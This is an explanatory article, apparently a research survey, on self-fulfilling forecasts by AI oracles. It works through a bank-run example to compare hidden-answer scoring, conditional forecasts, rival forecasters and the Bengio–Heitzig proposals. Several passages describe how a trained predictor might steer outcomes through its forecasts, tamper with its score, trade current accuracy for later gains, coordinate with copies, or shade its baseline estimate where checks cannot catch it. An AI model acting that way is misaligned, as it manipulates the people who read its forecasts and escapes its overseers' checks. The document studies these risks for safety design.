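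Neither newspaper has a reason to announce 100% if it takes its rival's forecast as given. If the rival announces 100%, the best response is 94.6%, which scores 0.898. The rival's best response is then lower still, and the two forecasts fall to about 88%. Ordinary training, which adjusts each system to the outcomes it observes, should have the same result. Each system would have to treat its own decision as determining the other's for both to stay at 100%. In the discussion of the contest, Christiano argued that people should ask which model training would select, instead of assuming that a model will do whatever earns the most reward. By that standard, such coordination is a risk if something other than ordinary training favours it, such as selection among groups of systems.

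### What the training may leave in place

Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke overstated the safety of their designs, and lists problems that hiding the forecast does not solve. One is that the system may not learn the aim its designers intended, which is to answer this question correctly in case the answer is hidden.

Unlike training on old records, counterfactual scoring can distinguish a system that ignores its influence from one that exploits it, because the hidden cases are drawn from live questions. When the baseline is 30%, a system that forecasts 10% because it has worked out that this would come true if people read it scores 0.50 on average when hidden, while the honest answer of 30% scores 0.58. A system that forecasts 90% scores −0.14. Since the system can't tell which forecasts people will read, steering lowers its average score on the hidden ones.

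However, the correction comes late. A capable system might infer from what it knows about banks that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, without ever having been rewarded for one. If 1% of its answers are hidden, there is a 37% chance that depositors will read all of its first hundred.

The recorded outcome is another weak point. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to Dai that a physical system computes the score, and the oracle might find a way to affect it. Dai first answered that a simple comparison of two stored numbers should be hard to hack. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't reward tampering with the score, so any tampering would come from a flaw in what the model had learned and not from the scoring. Building on this, Dai came to think that the designers need something stranger, a system that aims for accuracy while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome,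 even when it does. He wondered whether training would produce such an unnatural agent.

The same discussion took up whether a system might sacrifice accuracy on one question to do better on later ones. A commenter, Ofer, described a training method that scrambles the whole model whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The models that survive longest are those that keep succeeding by any means, including making future questions easier. Dai observed that ordinary gradient descent should push the other way, since it penalises any loss of accuracy on the current question. Hubinger was less confident, because he thought training may find models that pursue longer-term results more easily. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment to settle the question.

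### Who decides what "hidden" means

The oracle predicts what happens when people don't see its answer, so someone has to make sure that case produces a result. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical example, an oracle can say whether a treatment works only if someone gives the treatment and records the result when the answer is hidden. In the contest post, Armstrong suggested asking which team of researchers to fund. The funders would commit that, if the answer was hidden, they would choose two teams at random, pay both for a year, and compare them.

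The newspaper has to decide what to print in place of a hidden forecast. The options below assume that depositors react to a substitute figure exactly as they would to a real one.

| What happens when the forecast is hidden | What the system learns to say | True probability of a run once depositors read that |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors carry on as if the newspaper made no forecasts | 30% | 24.6% |
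| The missing figure alarms depositors | 70% | 71.8% |
| The central bank guarantees all deposits, on those days only | 0% | 8.1% |
| The newspaper prints 55% instead | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| The newspaper prints 90% instead | 90% | 90% |

In every row, the system is honest and has exactly one best answer. But an editor who can choose the substitute figure can set the true probability of a run anywhere from about 9% to about 93%, which is slightly more steering power than the forecaster originally had. Leaving the space blank gives the editor less control, though the effect depends on how readers interpret it.

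Counterfactual scoring therefore takes the choice away from the forecaster if the draw is unpredictable, rival forecasts are withheld at the same time, and people don't act on guesses about the missing figure. Published forecasts still influence depositors and may be wrong once read. The remaining choice belongs to whoever decides what happens on days when the forecast is hidden. That choice is easier to supervise than one made inside a trained system, because the rule can be written down and published before the first forecast.

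## Do conditional questions or rival forecasters remove the choice?

Hiding a forecast keeps it from reaching the depositors. A payer who wants to publish every forecast can instead change the question, so that the right answer no longer depends on how readers respond to the forecast. Alternatively, the payer can pay forecasters for beating each other, so that none of them profits from moving the outcome.

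### One forecast for each circumstance

As an example of a conditional forecast, Boeken and colleagues mention climate projections, which give future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

The main example is an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. In this simplified case, distancing always prevents an outbreak, and an outbreak always follows without it. A forecast of 80% leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 20% leads to no distancing and many infections, so no single forecast can be accurate. If the officials instead ask for the chance of many infections with distancing and the chance without it, the correct answers are 0% and 100%. The officials then choose distancing, and both answers remain correct because that choice doesn't change what would happen with or without distancing.

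Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant" given a circumstance A if, once A is fixed, the outcome's probability does not depend on the forecast. This holds when the forecast affects the outcome only through A and no hidden cause affects both A and the outcome. Each circumstance then has exactly one correct forecast, so the forecaster cannot choose among several self-fulfilling ones.

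They also prove a converse. Suppose a payer knows which things influence which, but not how. If the forecast can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses A, the payer can't be sure in advance that any correct forecast exists, because readers on that route might make every forecast wrong. For a particular group of readers, there may still be one correct forecast or several.

Forecast-invariance also simplifies retraining. If every circumstance has some chance of occurring whatever the forecast, fitting a model once to the latest outcomes gives the correct conditional forecast, and further retraining doesn't change it. In the bank example, by contrast, the result of retraining depends on the starting forecast.

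### Paying for honest conditional forecasts

Even when a question has only one correct answer, a forecaster may not give it. Suppose an investor chooses between two projects that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, and always picks the one with the better forecast. Boeken and colleagues calculate the forecaster's Brier score for such a case, using the negative of the squared error so that higher is better. An honest forecaster expects −0.25, because the investor picks the first project, whose outcome is harder to predict. A forecaster who reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second expects about −0.19, because the investor then picks the second. Nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong, since nobody tries the first project.

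They proved that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this for every possible reaction, so they propose two other ways of paying. One pays the forecaster according to how well the decision maker does. If a success is worth 1, the lie costs the forecaster money, because the investor succeeds only 25% of the time. This payment alone doesn't reward accurate probabilities, because the forecaster could say 90% for the first project and earn the same. The payer adds a small ordinary score for the forecast of the chosen project, scaled so that it can never outweigh the difference between two projects. Here that difference is 0.25, so suppose the payer adds 0.2 times a score of 1 minus the squared error. Honest forecasts then earn 0.65 on average, and the lie earns about 0.41.

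The method requires the payer to put a value on every outcome and to know a minimum difference between any two options. The forecaster then works towards the outcomes the payer values, which is useful if the payer is the person they affect.

The other method, which Boeken and colleagues apply to each circumstance separately, bases payment only on estimated error. It requires that some correct forecast exist but doesn't require forecast-invariance, so it can be used in more cases. However, it still gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another.

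### The bank with and without a guarantee

Suppose the central bank might guarantee all deposits, and the newspaper publishes the chance of a run with the guarantee and the chance without it. With the guarantee, depositors have no reason to queue, so 0% is the only correct forecast. Without it, depositors react to the no-guarantee forecast as before, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct again. Conditioning on the central bank's decision doesn't stop the forecast from affecting the outcome through depositors' reactions.

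The newspaper may even gain a new choice, over whether public money backs a bank's deposits. Suppose the central bank guarantees deposits whenever the forecast without a guarantee is 50% or more. If the newspaper prints 10%, there is no guarantee, and about one in ten such banks suffers a run. If it prints 90%, there is a guarantee and no run. The 90% is still correct, because without the guarantee, depositors who read it would have caused a run nine times in ten, but this is never tested. Under the quadratic score, the newspaper earns 1 for correctly forecasting no run under the guarantee and an average of 0.82 for the 10% forecast, so a newspaper that maximises its score would print 90%.

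The newspaper could instead condition on something closer to the run, such as the length of the queue at noon. If the forecast affects the bank only through the length of the queue, the chance of collapse given a queue of 500 people has one correct value. The bank could use that number to decide how much cash to keep. A depositor reading the newspaper at breakfast, however, wants to know how long the queue will be. Several forecasts of its length can be self-fulfilling, so the forecaster still has to choose among them.

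Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention a study of Covid forecasts for Germany and Poland, in which forecasters predicted only a short time ahead so that new health measures would have little effect on the outcome. This approach works if people react more slowly than the event unfolds, but depositors react too quickly for it.

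Conditional forecasts work best when one reader makes one decision and the outcome follows from that decision. The forecaster can then no longer choose among self-fulfilling values, but it can still lie about the options the reader doesn't take.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to prevent such lies without requiring the payer to put a value on outcomes. Its example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it.

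A predictor that maximises its score would announce exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying. Under the quadratic score, the predictor scores 0.74, but it would score at most about 0.18 with any forecast high enough to bring extra care. Asking for two conditional forecasts doesn't solve the problem if there is only one predictor. If it honestly forecasts a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it, the patient gets the care and the predictor scores 0.68. If it keeps the 90% forecast but says 95% with extra care, the unit withholds the care, the 90% forecast proves accurate, and the predictor scores 0.82.

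Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, each earns

its own score − its rival's score.

The payments always add up to zero. If a patient's outcome becomes easier to predict, both scores rise equally and their difference stays the same, so neither predictor gains from steering the unit towards predictable outcomes.

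The unit also needs a rule for combining the forecasts, and for each option it believes the lower of the two risks. Suppose both predictors forecast a 95% risk with care, so the unit withholds care and both earn zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the unit gives care. The honest predictor then scores 0.68 and its rival about −0.45, so the honest one earns the difference, about 1.13. Understating the risk without care also fails. If one predictor puts that risk at only 10%, the unit withholds care whatever the other says, and the other wins by reporting the true 90%.

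Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium under these rules, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option they would have preferred if they had known the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the other options, but their forecasts for those options may still be inaccurate. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments of this kind can achieve this.

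The theorem depends on all predictors knowing the true probabilities. Under the quadratic score, a predictor that always predicts 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant from a better-informed rival's score gives the rival the same incentives as its own score alone, so it may again gain from steering. Hudson leaves the case of predictors with different information to future work.

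Believing only the most favourable forecast may also be hard to stick to, since it means ignoring the others. Averaging works if there are two predictors and the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not raise the average enough for the decision maker to choose the best option. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that averaging still works if predictors can act in groups, or if the decision maker occasionally leaves out one predictor at random.

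The list of options has to be detailed, because predictors can still influence whatever it leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A predictor could then steer the diner towards a cheap meal by predicting that they will not enjoy it. A detailed list can be very long, but the decision maker can avoid comparing every pair by splitting the list in half, asking what would follow if the final choice came from each half, keeping the better half and repeating. For 1,024 options this takes ten comparisons.

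### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the payment rule on small neural networks acting as predictors in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. Another network, with random weights, set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that the forecasts made look best. The training let the predictors learn from their own effect on that choice, an influence that ordinary training leaves out.

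Without the joint payment, the predictors became most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the joint payment, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising. Hudson had a predictor compete either with an identical copy of itself or with a slightly different one, made by switching off random parts of each copy during training, and the two versions did about equally well.

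In a second experiment, Hudson took predictors that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Making them compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing their influence from the learning signal. Competing against a slightly different copy reduced steering faster and by more. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they reward the more accurate copy for getting its preferred action chosen.

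The results held when the decision maker averaged the forecasts, when predictors were scored with the Brier score, and when more than two predictors competed. But in every version the forecasts affected the outcome only through the decision maker's choice of action, so the environment was forecast-invariant by design. The experiments therefore don't show how rivalry affects outcomes when a crowd reacts directly to a plain forecast.

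### Two newspapers and one bank

The following calculation applies Hudson's payment to Oesterheld and colleagues' bank. It comes from neither paper. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts a and b, and depositors react to the mean, m. The true probability of a run is then f(m). Under the quadratic score, the first newspaper's score minus its rival's is

2(b − f(m))² − 2(a − f(m))² = 4(b − a)(m − f(m)).

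The newspaper with the lower forecast therefore wins when the true probability is below the mean, and the other newspaper wins when it is above. For this bank, the true probability is below the mean when the mean is between 10% and 60% or above 90%, and above the mean otherwise.

The table shows which forecasts a newspaper could win by switching to if all the others stay at one of the three self-fulfilling values. When there are three newspapers, each one's pay is its score minus the average score of the other two, and depositors react to the mean of all three forecasts.

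| Forecast of the other newspapers | Winning switch with two newspapers | Winning switch with three newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 60% | Any other forecast | None |
| 90% | Any forecast below 30% | None |

With two newspapers, competition leads both to forecast 10%. If both say 60%, either one gains by moving in either direction. If both say 90%, one can gain by announcing 0%. The mean falls to 45% and the true probability to about 41%, so the 0% forecast is badly wrong but slightly closer than the 90% one. The rival's best reply to 0% is about 9%. If both say 10%, neither can gain, because even a forecast of 100% raises the mean only to 55%, where the true probability is still below the mean and so closer to 10%. Since 10% beats every other forecast head to head, it is the only equilibrium, even if the newspapers may randomise.

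Rivalry also removes the incentive to exaggerate. A single newspaper scores best by announcing that a run is certain, but a newspaper that says 100% loses to a rival that says 90%. In the other bank example, where 40% is the only self-fulfilling forecast, a single newspaper would announce 0%, while two rivals would both announce 40%.

However, the newspapers settle on 10% because of where the dividing line between calm and panic lies, not because calm is better. The line is at 60%, and one newspaper acting alone can't raise the mean forecast from 10% past it but can lower the mean from 90% past it. If the line were below 45% and the outer forecasts stayed at 10% and 90%, the same payments would lead both newspapers to 90%.

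If the line were at 50%, a newspaper could beat a forecast of 10% by announcing more than 90%, and beat 90% by announcing less than 10%. The forecasts would form a cycle, with 100% beating 10%, 10% beating 0%, 0% beating 90% and 90% beating 100%, so the two newspapers would never settle on a fixed pair of forecasts.

With a third newspaper, all three self-fulfilling forecasts are equilibria again. When one of n newspapers changes its forecast, the mean moves by only 1/n of the change, so the newspaper gains only if the true probability moves more than n/2 times as far as the mean. With two newspapers, the true probability must move more than one point for each point the mean moves, and the bank's depositors sometimes react that strongly. With three, it must move more than 1.5 points, and their reaction never exceeds about 1.25, so the newspapers could all keep printing 90%. Depositors who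 reacted much more sharply might change this, but three newspapers would still be hard to move from 90%, since one of them alone can't push the mean below 60%.

Even with two newspapers, the result depends on how they look for better forecasts. If both say 90% and one tries 85%, the mean falls to 87.5%, the true probability is about 88.3%, and the newspaper that moved loses. Every small step down loses, so two systems that adjust gradually, as ordinary training does, would stay at 90%. Systems that search the whole range would find the jump to 0%. Rivalry therefore removes the choice here only for forecasters that can search widely, which are also the ones most able to steer when they have no rivals.

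Copies that treat their decisions as linked create a different problem. If each newspaper's system assumes that the other will print whatever it prints, every forecast leads to a tie and a payment of zero. The payments then give the systems no reason to choose 10% over 90%, or an accurate forecast over a wildly inaccurate one.

The outcome also depends on how depositors combine the two forecasts. If they believe the lower one, as Hudson's decision maker would, the newspapers again settle on 10%. If they believe the higher one, the newspapers don't stay at 10%, because a rival who announces 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and wins easily. A newspaper facing a rival at 90% could then gain only by overstating the risk a little, and it would gain almost nothing, so the forecasts would stay a little above 90%. Loan contracts that follow the lowest rating work in the same way, and in Manso's model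 of rating agencies, competition can lead to more downgrades and defaults. A website that shows depositors the higher of two forecasts instead of their average could therefore raise the chance of a run from 10% to about 90%, even if the bank, the newspapers and their pay stay the same.

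## Can a range or a rule fixed in advance replace the choice?

Two proposals from 2026 accept that a question may have several correct answers, and take the choice out of the trained system. In one, ordinary code picks among the self-fulfilling forecasts using a rule that its designers wrote and opened to inspection. In the other, the system replies with a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical definition.

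### Separating the prediction from the release

The written rule comes from the proposal for the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could forecast an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The accuracy of an election forecast could not then depend on its influence on voters. They also suggested that a second copy of the system check each forecast and withhold any whose influence on the world would violate ethical guidelines. Forecasts of an imagined world share the weakness Heitzig found in hidden answers, because readers live in the world where the forecast exists.

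In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a two-part system that can forecast the effects of its own answers. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates probabilities. The Scaffold is ordinary code that queries the Predictor and determines what to release. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes the aim in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as honest prediction by a system without goals of its own.

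The Predictor's designers start with a very broad set of possible causal explanations of the world, give each a starting weight, and fix a collection of records. The laws of probability then determine how likely any statement is given those records, and training pushes the Predictor's answers towards that probability, the only target. Nothing that happens after an answer is released counts as a reward or penalty in that training run, though the outcome may enter the records for a later run as one more fact to explain.

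The Predictor also has to treat a released answer as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside. A depositor who sees a newspaper print 90% has reason to suspect that somebody at the paper found a problem in the bank's accounts. If the Scaffold sets the figure to 90% to test what would follow, the figure is no evidence about the accounts and affects only what happens next. The question "how likely is a run if the newspaper prints 30%?" then has one correct answer, 24.6%, and the same question about 10%, 60% or 90% has its own correct answer. The Predictor therefore only fills in the reaction function and never chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts.

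Bengio and colleagues use a small example to show that a Predictor without goals can't steer towards a chosen outcome. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%. Every forecast between those limits is self-fulfilling, so a forecaster with a goal could steer the marker towards any spot. The ideal Predictor, however, gives the same answers when someone swaps futures that its starting assumptions treat as equally likely, a property they call consequence-invariance. Left and right are interchangeable here, so if the Predictor leans right by 10 points when the marker is five steps left of the start, it must lean left by 10 points when the marker is five steps right of it. It therefore can't drive the marker to a spot ten steps to the right, which would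 require leaning right in both places.

The protection has limits, which the paper acknowledges. A Predictor with this symmetry could still hold the marker at the starting point. A bank run and a quiet day are not mirror images, so the symmetry alone doesn't rule out a preference for one of them. The requirement is also hard to test from outside. The paper sets out the conditions such a system would have to meet and argues that training could produce one, but it doesn't present a trained system.

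### The rule for choosing what to release

The Scaffold has to turn the filled-in reaction function into something to print. Bengio and colleagues ask that a released value q satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability, y is the event, x is the background to the question, and "do" marks an intervention. In words, the Predictor should still give the value q after taking into account the effect of releasing it. They call this the performative prediction consistency constraint. If the Predictor has learned the depositors' reactions correctly, the constraint is the familiar f(p) = p, and 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy it.

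Sometimes no value would come true once released. The Scaffold may then release the value that comes closest. On the road where drivers change their behaviour abruptly at 50%, that value is 50%, and it is wrong by 40 points.

When several values satisfy the constraint, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit criteria that auditors can check. Bengio and colleagues list some acceptable ones: the Predictor's training objective, its calibration on the fixed records, its results on a fixed set of tests, how closely each candidate satisfies the constraint, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Most of these can't distinguish between the three candidates in the bank example. The training objective, calibration and test results describe the Predictor, which is the same for all three, and each candidate satisfies the constraint exactly.

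If the Scaffold's figures are rounded, the last criterion, choosing the most consistent value, does separate the three forecasts. The paper has the system store each released probability with a limited number of binary digits. With eight digits, the nearest available values to 10%, 60% and 90% are 10.16%, 60.16% and 89.84%, which miss the resulting true probabilities by about 0.09, 0.04 and 0.06 points. A rule that picks the smallest miss therefore releases about 60%, because the slope of the depositors' reaction is closest to 1 there and rounding opens only a small gap between the forecast and the true probability. Nobody writing such a rule would have intended it to select this forecast, which is unstable and brings a 60% chance of a run.

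The remaining option is to choose using harm estimates. The designers name a harmful event, and the Scaffold selects the candidate forecast that makes it less likely. If the event is a bank run, the newspaper prints the 10% forecast.

The Scaffold steers deliberately. It compares what each accurate forecast would bring about and releases the one with the better result, which is what people feared a hidden optimiser might do. Bengio and colleagues fairly openly describe the release policy as intentionally sensitive to consequences. They argue that this is acceptable because the agency is explicit and open to audit, whereas agency inside the Predictor would be neither. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues trace agency to the means to act, goals, and intelligence, and propose to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. A free choice among self-fulfilling forecasts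 is a means to act that even a system confined to answering questions would have. The Scaffold takes that choice away from the Predictor and makes it according to a goal that people chose.

The forecast then depends mostly on which event the designers define as harmful. Suppose they worry less about runs than about a badly managed bank continuing to collect people's savings for another year. A run would close the bank sooner, so the same code with the same Predictor would print 90%. Bengio and colleagues treat the definition of harm as a human decision and don't try to settle it.

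Another worry is that the Scaffold gets its harm estimates from the Predictor, so a Predictor that misjudged the harms could still determine which forecast the newspaper prints. The main theorem is meant to show that this is unlikely. Roughly, training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor if dangerous ones are rare among all Predictors with similar accuracy and training doesn't favour them. The supporting argument is that large harms would require many coordinated errors, which should be rare. But when two self-fulfilling forecasts tie, one error in the tie-break may be enough. The argument from rarity is weakest for a single high-stakes question, such as whether one large bank survives the week.

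### Giving no answer

The Scaffold may also release nothing. Before it releases a value, it asks the Predictor how likely the harmful event is if the value goes out and how likely it is if no prediction does. It compares the two as odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and withholds the value if the odds rise by more than a set factor. (The paper states this as a threshold on the logarithm of the odds.)

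For the bank, with a run as the harmful event, each forecast multiplies the odds as follows.

| Released forecast | Odds of a run, compared with silence, if the baseline is 30% | The same if the baseline is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 times | 0.05 times |
| 60% | 3.5 times | 0.64 times |
| 90% | 21 times | 3.9 times |

If the Scaffold withholds every forecast that at least doubles the odds, it can release only the 10% forecast when the baseline is 30%, but both the 10% and 60% forecasts when the baseline is 70%. The check removes the worst candidates but may still leave a choice among the rest.

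The method assumes that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that a separate analysis is necessary where withholding an answer carries its own risk, and a bank may be such a case. If the newspaper withholds only forecasts that would greatly raise the odds of a run, depositors who know the rule have good reason to think a missing forecast was a bad one. Its absence may then cause the run that the rule was supposed to prevent.

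Small effects can also add up. A hundred forecasts that each raise the odds of a wider banking crisis by 5% would all pass a check for a doubling. If the effects multiply, the odds rise about 130-fold. The paper requires a separate check on the whole series of releases and leaves the details of dividing the permitted risk to later work.

### Why a range needs a strict definition

Heitzig's preprint addresses a different worry, that an oracle might learn to steer outcomes through whatever rule it uses to pick among self-consistent answers. He proposes that, instead of picking one, the oracle announce a set of probabilities, defined without regard to which outcome is better.

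Requiring a published range to contain the true probability once people have read it is much too weak a constraint. "Between 0% and 100%" always meets it, and so do many narrow ranges. Suppose depositors react to a range as they would to its midpoint. If the newspaper prints "5% to 15%", the true probability of a run is 10%. If it prints "85% to 95%", the true probability is 90%. Both ranges are correct, so the newspaper has as much freedom as it had with single numbers.

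Heitzig's demand, which he calls strong self-consistency, is

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C is the announced set, C′ is any subset of it, and f(C′) is the true probability that results from announcing C′. C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing one of its subsets. These subsets include the empty set. Announcing the empty set gives no information and results in the baseline, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline. This rules out "85% to 95%" for a bank whose baseline is 30%.

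More than one set can still meet the requirement, so Heitzig takes the smallest. Building this set from below shows why a smallest one always exists.

1. Start with the empty answer. It results in the baseline, so add the baseline.
2. Work out the true probability that would follow from announcing the baseline alone, and add that.
3. Announce every combination of the figures collected so far, and add each result.
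4. Repeat until nothing new appears, adding any figure that the results approach without reaching.

Any strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline, and therefore the reaction to the baseline, the reactions to those two figures in combination, and so on. Every such set contains everything the procedure collects, so the procedure ends with the smallest one.

This works in general only if the procedure never has to discard anything, and it never does, because enlarging a set keeps all its existing parts. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which covers operations of this kind, then guarantees a smallest set that reproduces itself. Unlike the 1954 existence proofs, the theorem doesn't require continuity. Continuity affects only whether repeating the steps is enough to reach the set.

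This gives an answer even for the road where no single forecast comes true. With a baseline of 70%, the smallest set is 10%, 70% and 90%, provided that drivers who read several figures also cause jams either 10% or 90% of the time.

The definition has three other advantages. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast. The answer spans the whole scale from 0% to 100% only if every self-consistent answer does, so an uninformative answer is due to the question and not to the oracle's caution. Asking about "no run" instead of "a run" gives the mirror image of the same answer, unlike the scoring rule whose best forecast depended on which outcome the designer listed first.

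### A start-up and a broken answer

Heitzig tests the definition on his start-up with self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90%. The baseline is 40%. The founder reads the forecast and dislikes ambiguity, so a wide range pulls the outcome back towards the baseline. For a range with midpoint m and width w, the chance of success is

(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g(m) is the chance after a single forecast of m. If the founder reads "10% to 90%", the width is 0.8, g(50%) is about 42%, and the start-up succeeds about 41% of the time.

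The smallest self-consistent answer is awkward because it contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that. The baseline of 40% is one of these points. Announcing 40% alone makes the chance of success about 31%, so 31% is another. Announcing both figures together makes it about 27%, and so on downwards. The gaps between the points are real, since a finer calculation produces more gaps.

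Such gaps can arise even without the founder's dislike of ambiguity, for example if the bank's depositors react only to the highest figure in any set they read. With a baseline of 30%, the smallest answer is then a set that no newspaper would print: 30%, 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and so on down to 10%, with nothing in between.

The answer is also odd because it contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, although all three would come true. The construction starts at the baseline, 40%, which is below the dividing line at 80%, so it moves down towards 10% and never reaches 80% or 90%.

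Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, which he calls even-handed. It takes the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling single forecast. For the start-up, this is the whole range from 10% to 90%.

### Ranges for the bank

He removes the gaps from the first rule by allowing only unbroken ranges as answers. The smallest answer then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that a newspaper would reach if it started at the baseline and kept correcting itself.

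The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the reaction must be continuous and must never fall as the announced probability rises, which fits depositors but not drivers choosing a road. Second, announcing a range must never produce a reaction outside those that its individual values would produce. If depositors read "10% to 30%", their reaction must fall between 10%, the reaction to 10%, and 24.6%, the reaction to 30%. The theorem wouldn't apply if a vague answer frightened them more than any single figure in it. The bank's curve breaks the first assumption very slightly, dipping by about a hundredth of a point for announcements under 0.7%, but none of the answers below includes values that low.

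With a baseline of 30%, repeated correction lowers the forecast to 10%, so the newspaper prints "10% to 30%". With a baseline of 70%, correction raises it to 90%, so the newspaper prints "70% to 90%". The even-handed range is "10% to 90%" in both cases, which is as wide as the forecaster's steering power.

Rounded outwards to whole percentages to avoid claiming too much precision, the lower end falls from 30% to 24%, 19%, 15%, 12% and 10%, where it stops. Under the theorem's two assumptions, the newspaper needs to know only how depositors would react to a handful of single figures. Without those assumptions, it might need to know how depositors would react to any of the 5,151 ranges with whole percentages as their ends.

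Questions with more outcomes are harder. If the newspaper gives separate probabilities for a run that the bank survives and for a collapse, the answer is a region in a plane. Heitzig proves that a finite procedure can find this region to any chosen precision. For a precision of 5 points, his upper bound is about 3.3 billion steps, though a real calculation would probably stop far earlier.

The construction also fits the Predictor and Scaffold quite well. A network could estimate the probability of a run under each hypothetical announcement, and a separate search could compute the range from those estimates. After the newspaper prints "10% to 30%", an ordinary scoring rule can compare the network's single estimate for that announcement with what happened, so no special method for scoring ranges is needed. Heitzig adds the condition that training must not adjust the network according to which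 range the search found. He proposes using the rule to break ties without discretion at the step that Bengio and colleagues leave to audited criteria, but notes that their Scaffold releases one number while his rule produces a set.

### What readers do with a range

Given a range such as 10% to 30%, each depositor still has to decide whether to go to the bank, and the outcome depends on how depositors interpret the range. The table applies the bank's reaction function to readers who act on the bottom, the middle or the top of the range. All three interpretations satisfy the theorem's assumption, so none of them changes what the newspaper prints.

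| Printed range | Probability of a run if readers act on the bottom | If they act on the middle | If they act on the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 10% | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| 70% to 90% | 71.8% | 82.1% | 90% |
| 10% to 90% | 10% | 47.6% | 90% |

The printed range is correct in every cell of the table. Readers' habits change the probability of a run by about 15 to 18 points for the narrower answers, and by the full 80 points for the even-handed answer of "10% to 90%". A headline writer who turns that answer into "Bank run up to 90% likely" has the steering power that the rule took away from the forecaster, and can use it without printing anything false.

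Wide ranges are also less useful. A bank examiner who would step in at a 50% risk learns nothing from "10% to 90%", but can conclude from "10% to 30%" that there is no need to step in. An examiner with a 20% threshold would learn from "10% to 30%" that the case is unclear. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could act when the whole range lies on one side of a threshold and otherwise refer the case to a person. In the bank example, a check using the even-handed rule would refer almost every case.

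The narrower rule, however, depends heavily on the baseline. The newspaper prints "10% to 59%" if the baseline is 59%, and "61% to 90%" if it is 61%. These ranges don't overlap, yet it takes about 9,200 hidden forecasts of similar banks to tell the two baselines apart. An oracle could steer by shading only its estimate of what happens when it says nothing, and hiding forecasts is the only way to catch this.

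Running the range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast would not fix this, as Heitzig explains. In the bank example, the stable forecast nearest to a baseline of 55% is 90%, so the newspaper would print "55% to 90%". But announcing 55% results in 53.8%, which is outside the range, and further corrections lead down to 10%. The rule would also switch from one stable forecast to the other at a baseline of 50%, halfway between them, where nothing in the depositors' behaviour changes.

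Refusing to consider outcomes can do harm too. If the baseline is 70%, a Scaffold that selects for fewer runs prints 10%, and about ten banks in a hundred have a run. Heitzig's narrower rule prints "70% to 90%", and if readers act on the middle of that range, about 82 do, 12 more than if the newspaper had printed nothing. Anyone who thinks a forecaster should never choose what happens will accept those runs for the sake of neutrality, but anyone who holds the newspaper responsible for what it prints will find them hard to defend, especially since 10% would have been just as accurate.

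It is also unclear which neutral rule to use. Heitzig describes a real modelling choice between saying as little as possible (the narrower rule) and treating all the self-fulfilling forecasts alike (the even-handed rule), and he lists it among his open questions. If readers act on the middle of the range, the even-handed rule leads to runs on about 48 of every 100 banks whether the baseline is 30% or 70%. The narrower rule leads to about 16 runs at a 30% baseline and 82 at a 70% baseline.

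## Can any remedy remove the choice completely?

Heitzig's two rules for printing a range are both neutral between a run and a calm bank, but someone still has to pick one of them. None of the papers shows whether every remedy leaves a choice like this. Heitzig comes closest when he writes that several values usually satisfy the self-consistency condition and that "choosing among them is an act". The argument below starts from that remark, but neither the argument nor its calculations for the bank appear in any of the papers.

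### What an answer can look like

Suppose at least two different forecasts of a bank run would each come true if published. The newspaper can print one probability or several, and a single probability either comes true or doesn't. Its answer must therefore do one of these things:

- give up self-consistency, as when the newspaper prints a baseline of 30% and the true probability becomes 24.6%;
- pick one self-fulfilling forecast by some selection rule, which may be a line of code, an editor's judgement or an accident of training;
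- cover several values and leave readers to decide how to act on them.

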